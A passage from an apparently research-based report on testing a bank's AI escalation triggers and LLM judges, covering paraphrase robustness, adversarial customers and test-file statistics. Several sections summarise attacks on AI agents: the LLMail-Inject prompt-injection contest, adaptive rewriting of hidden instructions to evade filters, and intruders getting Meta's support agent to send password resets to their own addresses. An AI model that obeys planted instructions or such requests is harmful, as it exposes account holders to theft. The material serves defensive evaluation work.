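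Strict checking may also remove the more unusual rewordings, which are the ones most likely to cause flips. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, two judges assessed 285 rewritten prompts on four criteria. The researchers dropped the 23 that failed with either judge and found no reliable change in four models' behaviour on the other 262. The procedure was fair, since they didn't look at the tested models' answers when deciding what to drop.

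A paraphrase used to test an escalation trigger has to preserve whether the trigger's condition holds, and a general check for similar meaning may get this wrong. A language model might rewrite the sarcastic message as "This is the third month you have charged me the fee. Thank you." This keeps nearly all the content but loses the complaint. "You've charged me that fee for three months and I'm fed up" has a different tone but is still the same complaint. The bank's reviewers should therefore check whether a reasonable recipient would treat each paraphrase as a complaint.

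### Rewording the text

Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models, which check another language model's replies for harmful content: two sizes each of Meta's LLaMA Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. Each model scores a reply's safety from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe. The replies answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset built to test hate speech detection.

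| Score of the original reply | Label flip rate across the six models |
|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | 36% to 75% |
| Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) | 0.06% to 0.8% |

Pinneri and Louizos don't give the size of each group, but the confidently unsafe one was probably very small. One model's rate of 35.71% matches 5 flips in 14 replies, and another's rate of 53.12% matches 17 in 32. If the count was 5 of 14, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 60%. The confidently safe group must have been far larger, because a rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 replies. The imbalance between the groups is well supported, but the individual percentages for unsafe replies are unreliable.

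We would expect part of this imbalance with any rare verdict. When nearly all replies score as safe, a very low score is often partly due to the particular wording, and rewording the reply then moves the score back towards the usual range. Some of the low scores may also have been false alarms that the rewording corrected, since Pinneri and Louizos grouped replies by the model's score and not by whether people found them harmful.

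The bank's alarms are rare too, so the bank would learn very little from an overall flip rate. If rewording changed the verdict on half of the 1,295 flagged conversations and on 0.5% of the other 98,705, the overall flip rate would be only 1.1%, even though half of the alarms would have disappeared. The bank should therefore calculate separate rates for flagged and unflagged conversations.

The rates don't carry over directly to customers' messages, because the reworded texts were a language model's replies. Many of those replies were polite refusals in complete sentences, whereas customers send fragments and make spelling mistakes, which could make the verdict change more often.

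The study also shows that the effect of a rewording can depend on the conversation. Pinneri and Louizos had the larger LLaMA Guard score a standard refusal and the alternative "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" after many different prompts. The alternative averaged 0.96, close to the standard refusal's 0.999. After at least one prompt, however, it scored 0.98 lower than the standard refusal, almost the whole scale. If the bank tests a phrase in only one conversation, it could easily miss such a drop.

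### Training a model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give similar scores to all versions of a reply. The method needs no human labels. The model scores the n versions, a formula chooses a single target score t for the whole set, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average distance from the target:

penalty = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

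The choice of target matters a great deal. With the mean as the target, the models drifted towards scoring everything as safe. Their verdicts rarely changed with the wording any more, but the models became less accurate on a separate set of human-labelled replies.

The formula that worked better checks whether a few versions score far above or below the rest. Suppose five versions score 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.52, so training towards it would teach the model that all five are safe. The formula instead takes the score a quarter of the way up the list, 0.25, so the set still counts as unsafe. If a few versions score far below the rest, it takes the score three-quarters of the way up. Otherwise, it takes a score slightly below the middle.

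With this target, the label flip rate fell from 36% to 15%, averaged over the three groups and six models. Accuracy rose by one to three percentage points in five models and barely changed in the sixth.

That average overstates the improvement because it gives the few unsafe replies as much weight as the many safe ones. Among replies that scored 0.5 or more, flips became more common in five of the six models, rising from 0.8% to 3.6% in the smaller ShieldGemma. Since most replies are in this group, the total number of flips may have gone up. Pinneri and Louizos also tried rescaling the scores, which can't move any reply across the cut-off and so changes no verdicts. This still lowered the same average from 36% to 21%, because it moved replies from one group to another.

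The trained models were also tested on styles absent from their training, including legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. Both ShieldGemma models and the smaller Granite Guardian improved in all three groups. The larger Granite Guardian got worse in two of them, and its label flip rate for confidently safe replies rose from 19% to 27%. Both LLaMA Guards also got worse on confidently safe replies. Some bank customers write like lawyers, so a bank that trains a classifier this way should keep a few writing styles out of the training data and test the classifier on them.

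### Rewording the rule

Weng and colleagues kept the case the same and changed the wording of the rule. Their judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a safety policy with six criteria, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". A language model rewrote the policy in three ways that should make no difference: restructuring sentences, using synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. For example, one clause forbids sharing private information without verified authorisation. The exception-first version first permits sharing once somebody has verified the authorisation, then forbids it otherwise.

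The researchers also compared a strict policy with a lenient one, where the verdicts ought to change. The strict version treats any violation as unsafe and has the judge choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version requires a clear and significant violation and leans towards "safe".

| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips: sentences restructured | Excess flips: synonyms | Excess flips: exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient |
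|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

A negative figure means that the judge changed its verdict less often after the rewrite than when it was rerun on the same policy, presumably by chance. Weng and colleagues report that equivalent rewrites changed at most 9.1% of verdicts beyond jitter, but Gemini 3 Flash's figure for restructured sentences is higher, at 10.4%. The loosened policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, and all but one of those 516 changes were from "unsafe" to "safe".

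Weng and colleagues conclude from this that the judges react about as strongly to cosmetic edits as to real changes in the policy. Their own figures contradict this for a large change, which led even the least responsive judge to change 32% of its verdicts. The conclusion fits a small change better, since weakening "must not" to "should avoid" produced excess flips of −2.5% to 6.1%, about the same as the cosmetic rewrites did. A bank that softens a single word in its rule therefore can't tell from the number of changed verdicts whether the judge responded to the change in meaning.

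GPT-5.6-sol, the only large frontier model in the test, flipped no more often after a rewrite than it did on identical text. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile because 31% of its flips came on clear cases after equivalent rewrites, but jitter is the likelier cause. Either cause can leave a customer's complaint unnoticed. Jitter would probably be lower on routine bank chats, because the test included an unusually large share of ambiguous cases.

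These results are a poor guide to which judge to buy. When the researchers repeated the test with a differently structured policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest excess flips of the four small judges (1.1% across the three rewrites combined) to the most (6.1%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. The figures also changed over time, which Weng and colleagues suspect was due to provider updates. In a later run with the first policy, Gemini 3 Flash's excess flips had fallen from 7.6% to 3.2% and its jitter had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%. The bank therefore has to test its own rule and repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

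Adding a version number and a note about the last review, neither of which is part of the rule, flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, before correcting for jitter. Most of these flips were to "unsafe".

### Yes-or-no questions and rating scales

In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges, far more than Weng and colleagues did, on 880 items from four tasks. Each judge answered every item four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instruction, while the item stayed the same. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

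| Task | Possible answers | Average excess flips |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1% |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7% |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5% |
| Choose the passage that answers a query | A or B | 3.4% |

Most of the difference comes from the number of possible answers. When the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and all others as "low", excess flips on the summaries fell from 18.1% to 7.4%. A bank could therefore ask a judge to rate dissatisfaction from 1 to 5 and escalate at 4 or above without losing much stability compared with a yes-or-no question. The bank should not give much weight to whether a customer scored 3 or 4.

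The 25 judges are also less varied than you would expect from a group that size, because seven came from the same company. After accounting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish an effect of more than two percentage points only for the summaries and the true-or-false statements. None of the judges came from OpenAI.

A low rate of excess flips can be misleading. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the statements through a direct connection, it never changed its verdict on identical text and changed 4.4% of its verdicts after a rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues then ran it inside agent software that sent the same items in batches of fifty, and it changed 9.0% of its verdicts on identical text and 10.0% after a rewording. The rate of excess flips fell from 4.4% to 1.0%, even though the total flip rate more than doubled. The bank should therefore also look at jitter and the total flip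 rate, and measure them in the software its customers will use.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The study compared five wordings of each judging instruction across twelve data sets and five models. Repeated runs with a single wording agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa fell to 0.24 in the paper's headline figure, or to an average of 0.40 in its breakdown by model and task. Ten people who rated items under the same rewordings reached a kappa of 0.80, so the wordings did not differ drastically. However, people who compared the wordings directly rated their equivalence at only 76 out of 100.

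In the study, the original wording of yes-or-no questions gave the same answer as most of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases, compared with 44.0% on rating scales, where often no answer had a majority. Yet kappa was slightly lower for yes-or-no questions, because it discounts chance agreement, which is high when nearly every answer is the same. For the same reason, overall agreement between two wordings of the complaint rule would mean as little as it did for the bank's two reviewers, so the bank should compare the lists of conversations that each wording flags.

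### Pooling several wordings

If a single wording is unreliable, the bank could ask the same question in five wordings and combine the answers. Subasic and colleagues tested this on three data sets with human scores. Answers to the original wording alone had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.49 with those scores. Keeping only answers that came up in more than half of the wordings raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63.

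Some of that gain probably comes from leaving out hard cases, since this method appears to drop every item on which no answer had a majority. On rating scales, that was about four items in ten. A trigger can't skip difficult cases. Averaging the five answers keeps every item and still gave correlations of 0.54 to 0.55. But Subasic and colleagues didn't compare either method with asking the *same* wording five times, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from varying the wording.

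Using five wordings also takes five model calls per conversation. Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the extra calls were worth making, which cut the average to about two calls. For yes-or-no questions, they suggest skipping the pooling because the first wording's verdict so often matches the majority.

Pooling verdicts by majority vote makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, so a complaint that the judge usually misses becomes even less likely to be caught. If each of five wordings has an independent 60% chance of catching a complaint, a majority vote catches it 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the vote catches it only 32% of the time.

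### Consistent and wrong

A trigger can give the same verdict however a complaint is reworded and still miss every indirect complaint. Suppose 300 of the bank's 500 complaints are openly worded and 200 are indirect, and rewording an indirect complaint leaves it indirect. Trigger A catches every open complaint and no indirect ones. Trigger B has a 90% chance of catching any complaint in any wording, independently each time.

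| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Open complaints caught, of 300 | 300 | 270 |
| Indirect complaints caught, of 200 | 0 | 180 |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Complaints whose verdict changes after one rewording | 0% | 18% |
| Label flip rate with ten rewordings | 0% | 69% |

Trigger A is more consistent than trigger B by any measure, so a bank that chose its trigger by label flip rate would choose A, even though A misses 200 customers a month and B misses 50.

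JudgeSense reports a similar result. Its stability score, by design, doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. On the summaries, Mistral Medium gave the same rating under both wordings 89% of the time, more often than any other judge, but no judge matched the experts' ratings on more than about 45% of the summaries.

A consistency test therefore needs to be paired with one in which the right answer changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the research organisation RAND that generates both kinds of test and lets a person accept, edit or reject each one. The judge should keep its verdict when a rewrite preserves the meaning and reverse it when a rewrite reverses the correct answer. In a trial with four judges, paraphrases generally caused the least trouble, while blank lines, extra spaces and indentation often caused more. Most of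 the tests had only ten items, so a single item could move a score by ten percentage points.

For the bank, one such pair could be "Third month running you've helped yourselves to that fee. Lovely." and "Third month running you've waived that fee. Lovely." Trigger A doesn't fire on either. It would pass any number of paraphrase tests on the first message, but comparing the two messages shows that it doesn't distinguish a complaint from a thank-you.

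Paraphrase tests are still worth running, partly because they take little work. If a trigger gives different verdicts to two messages with the same meaning, one verdict must be wrong, and the tester doesn't have to decide which. Among complaints, the average share missed across the two wordings is therefore at least half the flip rate. For trigger B, a flip rate of 18% means it misses at least 9%, close to the true figure of 10%. For trigger A, the minimum is zero, but the true figure is 40%.

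## What changes when the user wants to avoid or force escalation?

So far the bank's customers have chosen their words without thinking about the trigger. Some users do think about it, and they want it to fail in a particular direction:

| User | Error the user wants | Harm if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster using somebody else's account | Missed case | The account holder loses money |
| Customer who wants a person at once | False alarm | Other customers wait longer for staff |
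| Customer who wants a refund that isn't due | Whichever leads to the softer decision | The bank pays, and eventually its other customers do |
| Impostor posing as a regulator | False alarm | Staff may release confidential records |
| Test shopper who hides the role | Missed case | Almost none, since the shopper came to see ordinary service |

Fraud does the most damage when the agent can change an account by itself. In spring 2026, intruders asked Meta's AI support agent to reset the passwords of Instagram accounts they didn't own and to send the link to an email address they controlled. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. According to SecurityWeek, there may be fewer victims because the rightful owners may have requested some of the resets. The Office of the Maine Attorney General lists 17 April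 as the start of the breach and 31 May as the day Meta discovered it.

Customers who want a person are far more common than users who want to avoid escalation. The 78% in the title of Twilio's *Why 78% of customers try to bypass your AI agent* comes from the company's own survey of consumers, and Tom's Guide publishes advice on which words get a customer through to a person. Many of the resulting escalations aren't false alarms, because a plain request for a person meets any rule that honours such requests. They are false alarms only if the customer feigns something else, such as fury about a bill.

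*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) studies customers who want money they aren't owed. Its benchmark has 100 scripts across ten kinds of customer service, and the five models tested were most vulnerable in airline support. The agents had no tools, and two language models graded only their first replies, so the test measured what an agent would promise but didn't measure a company's losses. Zhang worries that a small fraction of users can shift costs onto everyone else.

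### Why average recall is a poor guide

Recall is an average over the wordings that people happen to use. If f(w) is the share of relevant conversations with wording w, and c(w) is the chance that the trigger catches that wording, then:

recall = f(w₁)c(w₁) + f(w₂)c(w₂) + …

A fraudster can ignore how common each wording is and look for one the trigger rarely catches, meaning one with a low c(w). Suppose fraudulent requests come in 100 equally common wordings, and the trigger always catches 99 of them and never catches the last. Its recall is 99% on ordinary traffic, but 0% against a fraudster who uses the hundredth wording. A larger test on ordinary traffic would estimate the 99% more precisely, but it wouldn't measure how well the trigger works against that fraudster.

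Repetition can defeat even a trigger with no permanent blind spot. Suppose a fraud trigger is as good as trigger B, which had a 10% chance of missing any wording. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts escapes is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

If a trigger misses 10% of evasion attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of evading it at least once. With a miss rate of 1%, that chance falls to about 10%, but a patient user reaches an even chance after 69 attempts.

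Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance of evading the trigger at least once in ten attempts can be higher or lower than 65%. The 10% miss rate may be an average over cases with different rates. If half the fraudsters face a miss rate of 20% and the other half a miss rate of zero, only 45% of all fraudsters will get through at least once in ten attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses the same effect in repeated attempts at mathematics problems and repeated attacks on models, where average success grew more slowly than it would have if every problem or attack had the same fixed chance of success.

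The bank can also stop repeated attempts by freezing the account the first time the trigger fires. A fraudster facing trigger B then has to get through on the first attempt, which happens 10% of the time. This protection is weaker if the fraudster can move to another account, and OpenAI reports that scammers very often respond to disruption by trying to start again.

Users who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. When an agent announces that it is passing the conversation to a colleague, the user learns that the trigger fired and can change the wording next time. Users also learn from each other. SecurityWeek reports that some criminals shared videos and instructions for the Instagram attack, so later attackers did not have to find a method themselves. The bank could hold a suspicious payment without saying why, which would slow down users trying to evade the trigger,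 but honest customers would then wait without an explanation.

### Detectors under deliberate pressure

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of detectors against people trying to beat them, a public contest in which 839 people wrote emails to a simulated AI email assistant. Each email had to make the assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for, without triggering a detector. The participants made 461,640 attempts over two phases. They knew how the defences worked, received feedback on every attempt and faced no penalty for failing, so conditions favoured the attackers.

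The organisers later reran the detectors on the emails that had succeeded in making the assistant send a message:

| Detector | Recall, first phase | Recall, second phase | Average attempts before a team's first success (first phase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, two versions | 60% and 68% | 43% and 49% | 89 |
| Detector that reads a model's internal activity, three versions | 76% to 95% | 90% to 99.8% | 159 |
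| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 506 |

The text classifiers did badly partly because many of the attacks resembled the instructions that fill real work emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues also set the cut-off for an alarm so high that none of their harmless test emails raised one, and a lower cut-off would have caught more attacks.

The judge's 99.4% also overstates the protection against a team working on the judge alone, because it is an average over emails written against many different defences. In one task, attackers had to extract a figure from another email as well as evade detection. Of the teams that tried this task against GPT-4o mini, 32% eventually got past the judge, compared with 60% for the text classifier. Only 17% got past all the defences together. The figure of 506 attempts is also rough, because it leaves out teams that never succeeded, and the number varied enormously from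 team to team.

However, in the first phase, about 19% of the emails that a detector flagged made the assistant send a message, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. An attacker who hides the request well enough to escape the detector often hides it from the assistant too. A bank fraudster faces a similar constraint, since the agent can't move money until somebody tells it to.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) shows that testing defences only against fixed attacks can mislead. It compares ten existing defences and the paper's own on tasks where text from an outside source contained a hidden instruction. The attacks came from a standard template in one condition, while in the other a program kept rewriting them in response to how the defended agent behaved.

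On the simpler set of tasks, no template attacks succeeded against PIGuard, a text filter, but 26.7% of the rewritten ones did. Against DataFilter, another filter, attack success rose from 12.8% to 33.8%. The program had found weaknesses particular to each filter, since the rewritten attacks succeeded slightly less often than the template against an undefended agent (52.5% against 59.6%). Liu and colleagues' own detector reads each sentence together with the user's request and the surrounding text, and attack success against it rose from 0% to 8%.

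Both studies concern hidden instructions to an AI rather than customers who conceal a reason for escalation, and the agent in these results was a small 2024 model, so the percentages don't carry over to the bank. But the bank should expect the same kind of gap between performance on a fixed set of test messages and performance against users who can keep trying.

### Training on hard cases

The obvious response is to train the trigger on difficult examples. Liu and colleagues added attacks that a language model had reworded to their detector's training data, then tested the detector on stronger, adaptive attacks it had never seen. On the simpler tasks, this kept attack success below 10% with almost no loss of useful work, and they could bring it to zero with a modest loss.

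On banking tasks, the training made the agent much safer with little or no loss of useful work, but on tasks involving the software site GitHub, the agent did much less useful work for a small gain in security. When nobody was attacking, the detector reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 65.8% to 57.6%, even without the extra training.

People may write better hard cases than a model does because they use more varied tactics. The contest's organisers published the contest emails partly so that others could train on them. But we can't tell from their results how much such training helps, because they changed several defences at once between the two phases. There is even less evidence for escalation, where SCOPE's invented conversations brought no gain. A bank that trains its classifier on fraudulent messages written to look ordinary also risks teaching it to suspect ordinary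 messages, which would make honest customers wait for unnecessary reviews.

### Rules about actions and accounts

A rule that depends on what the agent is about to do is much harder to evade by rephrasing. *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026) describes how older chatbots passed users to a human when they wanted to move money or change their data. The bank could keep that rule for large payments to a new payee, or for any payment within a day of a phone number change, since the user's wording can't alter either condition.

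In a notice quoted by Whittaker, Meta attributed the Instagram attack to a bug. The software didn't check that the email address in the reset request matched the one on the account. Ordinary code that compared the two addresses would have stopped the reset however the intruder phrased the request.

Limits on amounts work the same way, but the bank has to choose what to count. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a benchmark for complaint handling, caps goodwill payments at $200 per case. A customer who opens five cases could collect $1,000, so a limit per customer would be safer.

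Account history can help too. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared two classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts. When a program rewrote the bots' posts to look more human, the AUC of the classifier that read the text fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The other classifier used account age, follower counts and similar facts, so rewriting the posts couldn't affect it. Account history alone gave an AUC of 0.977. But 46% of the genuine accounts had a verification badge, compared with about 1% of the bots, so these accounts were probably easier to tell apart than most.

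For the bank, the main weakness of relying on account age is that a fraudster may have taken over a real customer's account with twenty years of clean history. Recent changes, such as a new device, are more useful than age, although Federal Reserve Financial Services warns that automated attacks can now imitate human typing and mouse movements.

These rules are hardest on honest customers in unusual circumstances, such as someone who has just bought a phone and needs to pay a deposit on a flat today. They can also encode prejudice. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that picks up the idea from a forum that customers who return a lot are cheats, and writes a rule to refuse their refund requests automatically. Sending such customers to a person is less harmful than refusing them. The rules also don't help with implied complaints, which needn't involve any action on the account.

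### Whole conversations and random checks

A fraudster can spread a request over several harmless-looking messages, so the bank may want to judge the conversation as a whole, which models still do poorly. *PreScam* (2026) assembled 11,573 scam conversations from victims' reports and found that models recognised some warning signs but struggled to follow how the risk grew from turn to turn. Detectors that read finished conversations may also catch a scam only after the money has gone. *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026) acknowledges that live use would require a verdict after each message.

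Keeping evidence across conversations would stop users from resetting it by opening a new chat. It would also mean storing more data about every user, and an innocent remark could delay a payment three months later.

With random review, staff check some conversations whether or not the trigger fires, so no wording can avoid it. Suppose the bank has a person check a random 2% of the agent's payments before they go out. A fraudster who makes one payment has a 98% chance of escaping the check, while one who uses the same trick on 100 accounts has an 87% chance of facing at least one. A single large theft will therefore usually succeed, and even when a fraudulent payment is checked, the reviewer still has to recognise the fraud. The checks also delay 2% of honest payments, and customers can't predict which ones. The bank could concentrate the checks on large payments, where a delay is easier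 to justify.

### Identity checks and limits on handovers

A bank can defeat even a perfect imitation of a regulator by calling back on the regulator's published number. For customers, it can ask for confirmation in its app. This check works only if the bank chooses the channel from its own records. In the Instagram attack, the intruder supplied the address, so sending a reset link there did not confirm who owned the account. The check is harder for people who have lost their phone or changed their number, and they are often the ones asking for help. Officials with a genuine request also have to wait for the call.

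Limits on repeated handovers would reduce false alarms from customers who feign anger, but they would mostly affect honest people. In a company survey published by Entrepreneur, 82% of customers had asked for a real person instead of an AI, and 68% of those (56% of all customers) had asked more than once, so repeated requests are hardly a sign of abuse. A bank that ignored a second request could also breach California's new rule on access to a person. According to Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

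The bank could instead limit what customers gain by forcing a handover. Angry customers could join the same queue as everyone else who asks for a person, and staff could apply the same refund rules as the agent. Customers would then have little reason to feign anger, although those who are really distressed would lose priority. Strict limits on the number of attempts make more sense for sensitive actions, such as password resets, because few honest customers need ten in a day.

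## What can a set of test messages prove?

Before releasing a trigger, a company usually runs it on a file of test messages, each labeled with the correct decision. The bank's file might label "I want to complain about the £35 fee" as "escalate" and "What is my card limit?" as "don't escalate". NatWest's trigger phrases were a file of this kind.

A file of test messages is good at catching regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. For example, if somebody deletes the exclusion for "No complaints" from the keyword list, a test containing "No complaints, thanks" will fail on the next run.

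The file also records what the rule is meant to cover. Once the bank has marked the message about the curt counter clerk "escalate" for Australia, a new employee can look up the decision instead of debating it again.

The bank can check its test file by breaking the trigger on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, planted eight faults in each of two customer-service agents. Their automatically written tests detected all eight in the airline agent but only four in the retail one. If the bank deleted the sentence about sarcasm from its judge's instructions and every test still passed, either the file doesn't test sarcasm or the judge handles sarcasm correctly without that sentence.

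### Good averages and simple failures

Testing a program one skill at a time is an old practice in software engineering. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted it to language models under the name CheckList. The tester lists the skills that a task needs, such as handling negation or typing errors, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with a known answer. "The food is not poor" isn't negative.
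- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a city, and the verdict has to stay the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet must not make its score more positive.

Google's commercial sentiment service misclassified 54% of sentences like "The food is not poor", and Amazon's misclassified 29%. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the Google, Amazon and Microsoft services were all wrong at least 90% of the time. A BERT model misclassified 85% of these, although it had scored 91.5% on film reviews that contained a negation. The reviews presumably contained other clues to the writer's opinion that the test sentences lacked. Current models would probably find all these sentences easy, but a model can still score well on average while lacking a particular skill.

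In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 29 such tests for hate speech detectors after interviewing 21 people whose organisations deal with online hate. Eighteen cover kinds of hateful message, and the other eleven cover harmless messages that resemble them. Two BERT classifiers that were close to the best of their time on ordinary test data (macro F1 of about 70) correctly classified only 13% and 12% of harmless sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die". Perspective, a commercial detector from Google's Jigsaw, classified 4% correctly. Another commercial product, SiftNinja, classified 96% correctly, but only because it labelled almost nothing as hateful, including just 9% of the hateful messages.

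SiftNinja's result shows why a test file needs both messages that should trigger escalation and messages that shouldn't. Röttger and colleagues made each harmless message by changing a hateful one as little as possible. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend scoring a message and its altered versions as a group, so that a model passes only if it gets all of them right. When they made similar small changes to ten existing test sets, leading models' performance fell by up to 25%.

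### Tests for judges and agents

A fixed list of tests doesn't suit every LLM judge. For example, extra blank lines shouldn't affect a judge of factual accuracy but may rightly matter to a judge of professional presentation. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) have a language model read a judge's instructions, work out which skills the judge needs and write tests for each. One test for a judge of toxic language starts with a neutral sentence about a neighbourhood programme. The model added, without any swear words, that the residents should get their material in very large print with pictures, an addition that should not lower the toxicity score.

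Ludwick and Hsiao compared their generated tests with RAND's fixed list across five kinds of judge. The generated tests found faults in all five, while RAND's list found none in the judges of toxicity and professionalism. They also ranked eleven models by how well each judged whether a summary was faithful to its source. The ranking from the generated tests had a correlation of 0.85 with one based on human labels, compared with 0.10 for the ranking from RAND's list. This suggests that the generated tests measure real differences in how well models judge, though they checked this for only one of the five kinds of judge.

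To test an agent, Lin and colleagues' program first talks to it to discover which conditions it applies, then writes tests in which each condition is met and tests in which it isn't. If a bank's agent may raise a cash limit only after the customer confirms two of four personal details, one test supplies two details and another supplies one. Depending on the type of business, 63% to 83% of the tests were valid and checked only for behaviour that the agent's instructions, tools or knowledge base defined, so somebody still has to check the tests.

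The program learns the conditions from the agent's replies, for instance when the agent explains a refusal. An agent that misses an implied complaint gives a polite answer with no explanation, so this method would probably overlook the bank's main problem.

### A test file for the implied complaint

The bank could write its own file with five kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Example | Right verdict |
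|---|---|---|
| Contrast pair | "You said the card would be here by Thursday. It's Monday." | Escalate |
| | "You said the card would be here by Thursday. It's Wednesday." | Don't escalate |
| Contrast pair | "Thanks for losing my form." | Escalate |
| | "Thanks for finding my form." | Don't escalate |
| Rewording | "card was meant 2 come thurs. its monday" | Escalate |
| Near miss | "My sister can't stand your app, but I get on fine with it." | Don't escalate |
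| Near miss | "Sorry, I'm hopeless, I've locked myself out again." | Don't escalate |
| Conversation pair | "When will the second £35 be back?", after two requests that led to nothing | Escalate |
| | The same question, after the agent has explained the temporary hold | Don't escalate |
| Outsider's message | Whatever somebody types when given only a situation | Reviewers decide |

The messages in the first pair differ only in the day, so the trigger has to detect that the deadline has passed. A trigger that never fires gets half of the paired messages right but passes no pairs. A trigger that uses only the latest message, as Weav's does, cannot pass any conversation pair. The rewordings need the check described earlier, that a reasonable recipient would still see a complaint.

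For the last kind of test, the bank asks people who have never seen the rule to write test messages. It might tell them: "Your bank took a £35 fee twice. Last week it promised to return one, and it hasn't. You want to stay polite. What do you type?" The instructions should avoid words like "complain" and "annoyed" because people would copy them.

The person who writes a rule is unlikely to think of every wording. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, 18 people with experience of language software each spent up to two hours testing a model. Those without guidance tested about three of the model's skills each and found 2.2 serious faults on average. Those given a list of skills tested between seven and eight and found 5.5. Even people who thought of the right skill often missed faults because their examples were too similar.

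Reviewers then label the outsiders' messages. In HateCheck, five people labelled every message, and the researchers removed any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They also left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. This leaves messages with clear labels, but if the bank did the same, it would lose many of its indirect complaints. It could instead keep the disputed messages in a separate list, without labelling them right or wrong, and review them whenever the trigger's results on them change.

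Gardner and colleagues estimate that writing 1,000 examples takes one person about a week, though this varies a lot. They advise writers not to look at a model's answers while they work, because the examples would then reflect that model's quirks. The bank may still want to write messages that target its own trigger's weak spots so it can fix them, but the trigger's error rate on those messages doesn't estimate how many complaints it misses in live use.

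### What fifty passes establish

Suppose the trigger catches all 50 complaints in the file. If its true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)⁵⁰. With a miss rate of 10%, that chance is only 0.5%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. The usual 95% limit is the miss rate at which n tests would all pass just 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

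For 50 tests, the limit is 5.8%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect.

A shortcut comes from taking logarithms. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so:

m ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gives 6% for 50 tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operating on more than 30 patients without complications.

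If the miss rate were at the 5.8% limit, the bank would miss 29 of its 500 complaints a month. The trigger would have to catch 299 test complaints in a row to bring the limit below 1%.

The same uncertainty is a bigger problem for false alarms. If the trigger stays silent on 50 harmless messages, its false alarm rate could still be 5.8%. At that rate, it would raise nearly 5,800 false alarms across the bank's 99,500 harmless conversations, compared with 995 from the current trigger. A test set this small therefore can't distinguish a usable trigger from one that would raise more false alarms than staff could handle.

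Many teams report error bars from a standard formula, in which p is the share of tests passed:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

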